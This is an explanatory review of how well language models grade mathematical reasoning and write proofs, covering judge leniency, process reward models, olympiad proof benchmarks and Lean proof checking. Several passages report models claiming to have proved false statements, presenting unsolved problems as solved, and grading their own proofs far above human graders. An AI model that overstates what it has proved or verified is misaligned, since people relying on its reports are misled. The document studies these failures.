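| Gave a sound solution full marks | 90.5% to 96.6% | 83.1% |
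| Marked down a flawed solution with a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Marked down a flawed solution with a right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

Of the flawed solutions with correct answers, o1 marked down the fewest, at 25.2%. GPT-5 marked down 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 the most, at 83.4%.

### Comparing the models with people

The 195 human participants, all American adults, each solved three problems and graded nine solutions. They were 6.3 points less accurate when grading flawed solutions with right answers than when solving problems, compared with a difference of at least 43 points for GPT-5. People took less time to grade a solution than to solve a problem, while the models wrote more when grading these flawed solutions than when solving problems.

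The comparison favours people in one respect, because they were given only problems from GSM8K. Just over half of the flawed solutions given to the models were to harder problems from MATH, where the models graded less accurately.

People were also stricter, marking down 17% of the sound solutions, compared with 3% to 10% for the models. The measure d′ from the syllogism studies adjusts for such differences in strictness. For telling sound solutions from flawed ones with right answers, d′ is about 1.6 for people, 0.6 to 1.2 for o1, 1.4 to 1.9 for GPT-5 and 2.3 to 2.8 for Claude Fable 5. (The ranges cover the possible rates of full marks for sound solutions.) These rough figures pool many items and people, but they suggest that GPT-5 could tell sound from broken solutions about as well as people could, and mainly differed in giving full marks more readily.

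### Missing steps and scrambled order

Some of the flaws are debatable. In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bicycle trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then skips the step 40 − 15 = 25 and concludes that he travelled 25 miles between stops. DeepSeek R1 identified the omission but gave full marks, on the assumption that the student had done the subtraction mentally. Many teachers would do the same, and the human participants' accuracy was close to chance on solutions with missing steps. The prompt included a warning against logical leaps, but none of its six examples showed one.

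A scrambled solution can also consist entirely of true equations that a reader could put back in order. GPT-5.4 gave one such solution full marks, describing the order as "not ideal" but reporting no real flaw. In this case the prompt did include an example of a scrambled solution, with a grade of 1, so the model departed from the marking scheme despite noting the problem.

These two flaws account for 487 of the 1,001 solutions. GPT-5 gave full marks to about 484 flawed solutions, so all its failures could have been of these two kinds. o1 gave full marks to about 749, so it must also have missed at least half of the solutions that were circular or had missing premises. The models generally caught circular reasoning, which makes the solution about Jeff's trucks an unusual failure.

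Leniency about missing steps is still a fault when the marking scheme requires those steps. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models grade 224 answers from real high-school mathematics exams, using a reference solution and a detailed marking scheme. One student wrote only that the sides of a triangle were all 3 "by the Law of Cosines" and then gave the correct area. An expert awarded 9 marks out of 14 because the student hadn't shown how to find the sides or that the triangle was unique. Gemini 3 Pro awarded all 14, on the grounds that the student's wording implied the missing algebra.

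Two human graders using the same scheme gave identical marks on 82% of a sample of 50 answers and never differed by two marks or more. No model matched the expert's mark on more than 38% of the answers. Gemini sometimes identified a serious error but still graded leniently. For example, the expert gave one trigonometry answer 2 marks, but Gemini gave it 11 because later steps followed correctly from the student's mistake.

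Models have similar trouble with explanations they wrote themselves. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to write deliberately bad explanations and then, in a separate prompt, to judge them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the original instruction, the models scored 0.79 for wrong answers with wrong reasoning, 0.58 for right answers with wrong reasoning, and −0.08 for right answers with incomplete reasoning. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because a model failed to write an explanation as bad as instructed.

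### Why the models approve

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the failure to answer confirmation bias, a tendency to approve reasoning because it ends in an answer the judge knows is right. They looked for evidence in what the models wrote, the models' internal activity and the effect of changing the answer.

For the first analysis, Claude Haiku 5.5 classified the judges' traces (or summaries, where developers hide the full text) by whether the judge solved the problem first or followed the student's steps, and by whether it missed, excused or penalised the flaw. Judges often solved the problem first. They missed or excused many flaws when the answer was right, but rarely did so when it was wrong.

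The classifications are not very reliable. On 100 traces that people also labelled, Claude's labels matched theirs 74% of the time on average. On whether the judge solved the problem first, agreement was 73%, but chance would give 51%, so Cohen's κ is only about 0.45. Claude put 47 traces in that category and people put 38 there, with 29 in common. The instructions also included failing to examine the student's steps properly in the definition of solving first, which builds part of the conclusion into the category. Claude classified the study's main example, the trace about Jeff's trucks, as following the steps rather than solving first.

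The second analysis used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activity. Sun and colleagues trained one on sound solutions that an open-weight model had accepted and flawed ones that it had rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe reached 89% accuracy on new solutions of the same two kinds but fell below 50% on flawed solutions that the model had accepted. As the model wrote its assessment of those solutions, its activity became more like its activity for sound ones.

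The researchers concluded that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of whether the reasoning is valid. But in the probe's training data, the model had accepted every valid solution and rejected every invalid one, so the probe could have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of validity. It would then fail on every flawed solution the model accepted, and its output would move toward "valid" as the model got closer to giving that verdict.

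A second probe, trained on all three groups, should avoid this problem. It still did poorly on the accepted flawed solutions overall, but results for each type of flaw complicate the picture. Such a probe recognised 84% of scrambled solutions as invalid, although GPT-oss-20B itself rejected only 23%. If the two figures cover the same solutions, the probe must have recognised at least 79% of the scrambled solutions that the model accepted. So the model's activity did contain information about the scrambling, and the failure came later, when it had to decide what grade to give. (A probe might also detect scrambling from something superficial, such as a solution that ends in the middle of a calculation.)

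For the third analysis, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and raised the final answer by one. They recorded the model's activity at the position of the wrong answer, then copied it into the model while it graded the original solution, a method called causal patching. Across four open-weight models, patching changed the verdict to "incorrect" in 52% to 86% of cases. Editing the text instead had a similar effect.

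Patching is the strongest evidence that the answer influences the verdict, because only the answer in the solution changes. But a grader should reject a solution with a wrong answer even if its reasoning is sound. In one case, the patched model rejected an empty, circular algebra argument because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and its trace contained no objection to the reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that approval depended on the answer, but not that the model would have detected the flaw without the right answer there.

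Three of the open-weight models accepted 27% to 37% of the solutions with missing premises. This is also hard to explain by answer confirmation alone, because no judge can work out the answer to a question that lacks a necessary fact. The models may have taken the missing fact from the solution itself.

### Damaging the reasoning and the answer separately

In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) edited 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems to separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the answer. They used a program to make the edits, so no model had to write convincing mistakes. The table shows how often three judges accepted each version.

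| Edit | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed wherever it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of a solution made no measurable difference. Changing only the final answer led the two larger judges to reject most solutions. When the same wrong answer also appeared throughout the reasoning, they accepted more solutions, even though these contained more errors. These judges seem to check whether the reasoning and the answer agree, which doesn't require solving the problem.

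The changed number is a mild flaw. It might be in an unimportant line, and a reader could take it for a typo if the surrounding steps still used the right value. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand how much each change mattered. The last two rows are better evidence, because a judge that worked through the mathematics should not prefer the version with more errors.

### Models trained to score steps

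Process reward models are trained to score each step of a solution, but they can still miss flawed reasoning when the final answer is right. Developers use them to choose among several solutions or to reward good steps during training. Sun and colleagues tested three. For the two Qwen models, they counted a solution as rejected if any step scored below 0.5. The smaller Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, rejected 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers, the best result of the three models on that group. It caught 91% of the circular solutions and 49% of those with missing steps.

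A model that scores lines one at a time can easily miss a gap in the reasoning. If someone deletes a line from a sound derivation, every remaining line may still be true, so the model has no false line to mark down.

The training labels may cause further trouble. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe a common way to produce them without human graders. A language model continues a partial solution eight times, and the latest step counts as correct if any of the continuations reaches the right answer. But a good model can recover from a bad step. If it does so 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is

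1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%,

so the bad step will usually get a good label. A reward model trained on such labels learns which steps can lead to the right answer, and not which ones are valid.

Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba found that a model trained on about 264,000 human-labelled samples located errors better than one trained on 860,000 samples labelled by this method. They also tested reward models on 521 solutions in which other models had reached the right answer through a faulty step. Their own two models, including the one above, found the faulty step 54% and 58% of the time on average, while none of the others exceeded 40%. The result usefully supports Sun and colleagues' results because the errors arose naturally.

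Another possible cause is an imbalance in the training data. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), wrong solutions often contain many correct steps before the first serious error. Correct steps can therefore outnumber incorrect ones in the data, which may teach a model to give plausible steps high scores.

### Benchmark scores that depend on a judge

A lenient judge makes flawed reasoning look rarer than it is. Suppose a share q of a model's correct answers have flawed reasoning, and the judge flags a share d of the flawed solutions and f of the sound ones. The share it flags overall is

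r = qd + (1 − q)f.

If q is 30% and f is 5%, a judge with GPT-5's detection rate of 51.6% would flag 19% of the correct answers. One with Claude Fable 5's rate of 83.4% would flag 29%. If d and f are known, q can be calculated as (r − f)/(d − f). But d and f depend on the kind of flaw, so rates measured on artificial errors may not apply to a benchmark's real solutions. People would need to grade a sample of those solutions, including enough with right answers and bad reasoning to estimate d.

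Repeated attempts make the problem worse. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts reaches the right answer. If c of n attempts were correct, the usual estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduced a stricter version, CoT-Pass@k, in which c counts only the correct attempts whose reasoning a judge approves. When k equals n, one approved solution is enough. Suppose a question has 20 correct answers, all with flawed reasoning, and a judge wrongly approves each with a probability of 16.6%, as Claude Fable 5 did on average. If its mistakes were independent, at least one solution would pass 97% of the time. Real mistakes are probably correlated, which would lower that figure.

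Taşaltı and colleagues found that at k = 64, requiring the judge's approval lowered scores by an average of 19.7 points for older models but only 4.1 for newer ones. The newer models may reason better, but a judge that overlooks errors would also produce a small difference, and the score alone can't distinguish between these explanations. With another judge, Gemma 4, most of the difference on one set of solutions may have come from judgements that ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend publishing how a judge responds to correct answers with damaged reasoning, and reporting its scores at more than one token limit alongside ordinary accuracy.

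A stricter prompt may just produce more false alarms. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) gave three models full solutions and asked them to find the first faulty step. The models reported an error in 88% to 94% of solutions with an inserted mistake, but also in 40% to 55% of the sound originals. The same models scored incomplete solutions far too high, giving an average of about 3 out of 4 for completeness even after the researchers had removed 70% of the middle steps.

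A reference solution can help a judge tell polished writing from sound mathematics. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), 16 of the 20 largest grading disagreements involved well-presented proofs with fundamental errors. But the paper's automatic grader could also be too harsh, sometimes treating a long argument as unproved because it omitted a trivial step. The judges in Mao and colleagues' study had both a reference solution and a marking scheme, but even the best judge was off by two marks or more on 26% of the students' answers.

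## Proofs graded line by line or checked by machine

A test can also require a full proof, so that an unsupported correct answer earns little credit. In 2025 the leading models scored far lower on such tests than on contests that grade only the final answer. By 2026 the best models were writing nearly perfect olympiad proofs and solving open problems, sometimes with a computer program checking every step.

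### Six problems from the 2025 US olympiad

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested eleven reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for high-school students who have done well in the AIME and similar competitions. They ran the first models within hours of the problems' release, so those models were unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. They added five models later. Each model attempted each of the six problems four times. The prompt asked for every step and warned that stating only the result would not be enough. Two judges graded each solution out of 7 using a detailed marking scheme. All judges had been in a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or had reached the final stage of selection for one.

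| Model | Human grade (out of 42) | Grade from o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 15.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 |

The best model earned 30% of the points, and seven of the eleven earned less than 5%. Most of the points came from the two easiest problems. The last column shows again that model judges are lenient. o3-mini gave its own proofs more than 20 times as many points as human graders did, even though it had the marking scheme and a correct solution.

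Problem 5 shows how much a final-answer test can give away. It asks for every positive integer k such that

(1/(n + 1)) Σ C(n, i)ᵏ

is a whole number for all positive integers n, where i runs from 0 to n. With n = 2, the expression is (1 + 2ᵏ + 1)/3, which is a whole number only if k is even. With k = 2, the next two values of n give 20/4 = 5 and 70/5 = 14. Anyone who got this far could guess that the answer is all even numbers, and would be right. But a proof has to show that every even k works for every n, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7.

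The judges recorded the first serious error in each solution and sorted the errors into four kinds: flawed logic, unproved assumptions, a hopeless approach, and mistakes in algebra or arithmetic. Flawed logic was the most common. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proved a claim for a single index and then used it for all of them. Models also extended patterns from small cases without proof, and o3-mini often dismissed essential steps as trivial. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the researchers couldn't find. The models almost always presented the problem as solved, though in two attempts o3 wrote that it had no rigorous solution.

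Petrov and colleagues trace some of this to training that rewards a boxed final answer. On Problem 5, QwQ correctly derived that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but then boxed only 2.

They were also concerned that all nine correct solutions to the geometry problem, out of 44 attempts, relied on long algebraic calculations rather than geometric insight. A correct calculation is still a proof, just as a complete search for six consecutive primes establishes the answer. But the complaint is reasonable as a matter of style, and such calculations may not work on harder problems.

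The low USAMO scores don't show how often models reached right answers by bad reasoning on earlier contests, because USAMO problems are also much harder than AIME problems. Scoring both the answer and the reasoning on the same problems would give a fairer comparison.

### Inequalities with the steps checked

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, made that comparison with IneqMath, a benchmark that includes 200 new test problems written by olympiad medallists. Each problem turns an inequality into a short-answer question that asks the model either to find the best possible constant or to choose the relation, such as ≤ or ≥, that always holds between two expressions.

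In one of the training problems, a, b and c are positive numbers whose product is 1, and the two expressions are

(b + c)/√a + (c + a)/√b + (a + b)/√c and √a + √b + √c + 3.

If a, b and c are all 1, both expressions equal 6. If a = 4, b = 1 and c = ¼, the first is about 14.9 and the second is 6.5. These two trials eliminate every option except "≥" and "none of the above". The correct answer is "≥", but the trials don't prove that it holds for other values of a, b and c.

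Sheng and colleagues used one model judge to check the final answer and four to check the steps for conclusions drawn from a few examples, logical gaps, improper rounding and arithmetic mistakes. A solution counted as correct overall only if it passed all five checks. The table shows five of the 29 models, all now old. Its last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps | Right answers that had sound steps |
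|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% | 8% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |

Grok 3 mini had the most correct answers, but o3 had the most solutions that passed every judge. A limit of 10,000 tokens lowered some scores. With a higher limit, o3's overall accuracy rose to about 31%, while o1's stayed at 8%.

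The step judges made mistakes, but too few to explain the drop. On 80 solutions that people had also labelled, the judges' agreement with the human labels ranged from 71% (for arithmetic) to 96%. Suppose all of o1's right answers had sound steps, and each judge wrongly failed sound solutions as often as it disagreed with people overall. If the judges' mistakes were independent, about 60% of these solutions would still pass all four judges, and o1's overall accuracy would be about 37% instead of 8%.

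However, o1 may have worked out some of the missing steps in its chain of thought, which OpenAI hides, so the judges saw only its final solutions. But the prompt called for rigorous steps, and logical gaps were the most common fault across all the models, appearing in 85% of solutions.

### Perfect scores and false theorems

Models improved quickly after these studies. IT-Online reports that in 2024, two Google DeepMind systems that used formal languages solved four of the six IMO problems and scored 28 points out of 42. In 2025, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five and scored 35, according to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*. It worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours, and the IMO's coordinators graded its proofs by the same criteria they used for students. OpenAI's model also scored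 35 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

In July 2026, models from the Chinese companies Xiaohongshu (RedNote) and Huawei got perfect scores. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that only 7 of the 666 human contestants did. The companies received the problems after the students sat the exam. Xiaohongshu said that the organisers graded its model's solutions and that the rules forbade human help.

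The USAMO results changed just as much. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), by some of the same researchers as *Proof or Bluff?*, describes MathArena, a platform that keeps testing new models on new problems. A panel of models graded proofs from the 2026 USAMO, and people then reviewed every solution. The table compares those grades with results from two other tests.

| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements it didn't claim to prove |
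|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

Having to write a proof was no longer much of an obstacle for GPT-5.5, but it still made a difference to other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on final answers but scored 21 points lower on proofs. The USAMO has only six problems, though, so it is better for showing general progress than for ranking individual models.

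The last column comes from BrokenArXiv, a set of 87 false statements. The researchers took results from the abstracts of recent papers and altered them, for example by reversing an implication, then asked models to prove them. A model succeeded if it recognised that the statement was false or admitted that it couldn't prove it. Since a false statement has no valid proof, any claimed proof must contain an invalid step. Invalid but believable syllogisms provide a similar test for simpler arguments.

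GPT-5.4 claimed to prove 62% of the false statements, although it wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs. Its claim to have proved something was therefore weak evidence that it had. The olympiad result still stands because people had checked those proofs. The prompt asked for a proof, so the model may have failed in some cases more because it went along with the request than because it couldn't see the error.

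Automatic grading has also improved, but unevenly. GPT-5.4 gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs the same overall score as human graders did, 47.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) tested 20 models as graders of proofs from the 2025 USAMO and found that even the best needed considerable improvement.

### How a proof checker works

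A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Most of the recent work uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. A theorem in Lean has a name, a statement and a proof. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* introduces the language with the theorem that 2 = 2. If the proof isn't ready, the word "sorry" can take its place. Lean then treats the theorem as an assumption, and a command that lists a theorem's assumptions will reveal the gap, as *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains.

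People and models rarely write every detail of a Lean proof. They use commands that fill in routine steps, and Lean converts the result into a complete derivation. A small program called the kernel then checks the whole derivation, so mistakes in the commands, or in the model that chose them, don't matter as long as the kernel works properly.

The argument about ducks shows why a plausible but invalid step can't pass. Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that no ducks are mammals, given that some ducks are birds and no birds are mammals:

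1. The proof takes an arbitrary duck, d, and assumes that d is a mammal. The aim is to reach a contradiction.
2. The premise that no birds are mammals works like a function. Given a proof that something is a bird and a proof that the same thing is a mammal, it returns a contradiction.
3. The assumption supplies the proof that d is a mammal, but nothing supplies a proof that d is a bird. The premise that some ducks are birds provides only some duck, e, that is a bird, and e may not be d.

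If the writer uses the proof about e where the function needs one about d, the kernel rejects it. It does so even though the conclusion is true, because it has no information about ducks beyond the premises. It would likewise reject Claude's olympiad proof, which covers only one index when it needs to cover all of them.

Passing this check is much stronger evidence than failing it. MathArena also includes 41 statements from recent research papers that models must prove in Lean, and the best result as of May 2026 was seven proved (17%). Some of the proofs would take thousands of lines and require mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean, so a model might have a good argument but be unable to write it in a form the kernel accepts.

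Models have nevertheless settled open problems this way. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an AI agent resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. All the proofs were in formal languages such as Lean.

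In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by a model, about 45% of them with Lean code. It soon withdrew three because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog. Lean's kernel catches sign errors that a tired reader can miss.

### What the kernel doesn't check

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but that statement may not be the one its author meant. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false even though it looks right, and no proof of it would pass.

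A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the theorem would be vacuously true and a one-line proof would pass.

Such mistakes can be hard to find in advanced mathematics. The startup Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, presumably because most errors in them would have made the theorem false.

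In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena found that the code proves a different result from the paper's main one. One paper's main result is a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. A Lean check is therefore informative about a paper's claim only if someone has compared the claim with the Lean statement.

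Someone also has to run the check, which can require a powerful computer. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. The proof compiled after Anthropic lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean's kernel has also had at least one fault that affected its soundness. Comparator, a tool described on Reservoir, reduces these risks by comparing a proof with a fixed statement and a list of permitted assumptions. It can also check the proof with a second kernel.

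Even a perfect check would not show how the model found the proof. The kernel accepts a valid proof whether the model copied it from a textbook, found it after thousands of failed attempts or worked it out directly.

Most reasoning outside mathematics and software has no comparable checker. A doctor could write a diagnosis in Lean, with the symptoms and some medical generalisations as premises, and the kernel could confirm that the diagnosis followed from them. This would show that the argument was valid, but it would be sound only if the premises were also true, which the kernel can't check.

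### Retrieval, reasoning and trust

The new proofs have sharpened a dispute about what reasoning models do. Kambhampati accepts that the models work, and told Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times" when asked about OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He still thinks the models are doing approximate retrieval from worked solutions in their training data. He argues that this process suits mathematics and programming because a program can check the results, which can then be used to train the model further. He expects models to fail when a problem needs more steps than their training has prepared them for, though newer models can handle more steps than earlier ones.

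Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says "the model is reasoning like a human would". He said that the unit distance proof came from the model's own chain of thought, without Lean. He also dismissed Apple researchers' earlier findings that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on puzzles past a certain size. He attributes the collapse to a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models and says that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem.

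Mitchell's demand that systems reach answers for the right reasons mainly concerns results that nobody can check. She accepts that people can use a system they don't understand if they can verify its output, and gives the example of AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein shapes.

If a problem was truly open, a verified proof is strong evidence against the simplest kind of retrieval, because there was no finished solution to remember. However, Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that a solution to a supposedly open problem may already be in the literature. Other solutions recombine known results and techniques, which can be legitimate research, and it can be hard to tell how much of a proof is new.

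Approximate retrieval is harder to rule out because it can combine remembered pieces in new ways. Suppose this produces a valid proof of some problem once in 1,000 attempts. With a checker to reject the failures, 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of yielding at least one valid proof. Success would then depend as much on the checker as on the model. A simple agent that alternated between generating proof attempts with a model and checking them in Lean reproduced all of the Erdős successes that Chaudhuri reports, though at greater cost on the hardest problems.

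A proof that a model finds in one attempt without a checker, as OpenAI's model did with the unit distance problem, is better evidence against this account. So is a high success rate on problems chosen in advance. Tao points out that companies announce successes and not failures, so the success rate is unknown. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore fixed a list of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them in Lean, and the other systems solved none. The problems were selected partly for their difficulty, so the low rate doesn't show that the successes were flukes.

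If retrieval can combine known ideas into long, valid and original proofs, it is hard to say how it differs from reasoning, since mathematicians also combine techniques they have learned. Kambhampati's hypothesis needs to predict something that wouldn't be expected from ordinary reasoning, such as failure on problems that are no harder but resemble nothing in the training data. Researchers can test that prediction with altered problems, but not with a finished proof.

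The proofs support only part of Bubeck's position. They show that the poor results from early 2025 no longer describe what the best models can do, but not that every earlier failure has disappeared. Checking that would require repeating the experiments on current models, which Bubeck agrees would be interesting. GPT-5.5 still claimed to prove 28% of the false statements in BrokenArXiv. The proofs are also little evidence that models reason as people do, because a very different process could produce the same valid argument. The chain of thought might help settle this, but OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of it for the unit distance proof, and experiments have shown that even a full chain of thought may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

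Mitchell's demand matters least where a proof checker is available, because a mathematician can rely on a verified proof without knowing how the model found it. But the same model may also give advice in subjects such as medicine that nobody can verify in time, and there the demand matters most. The model's success in mathematics would justify trusting that advice only if it reasoned as reliably about medicine, and a verified proof is very little evidence that it does.
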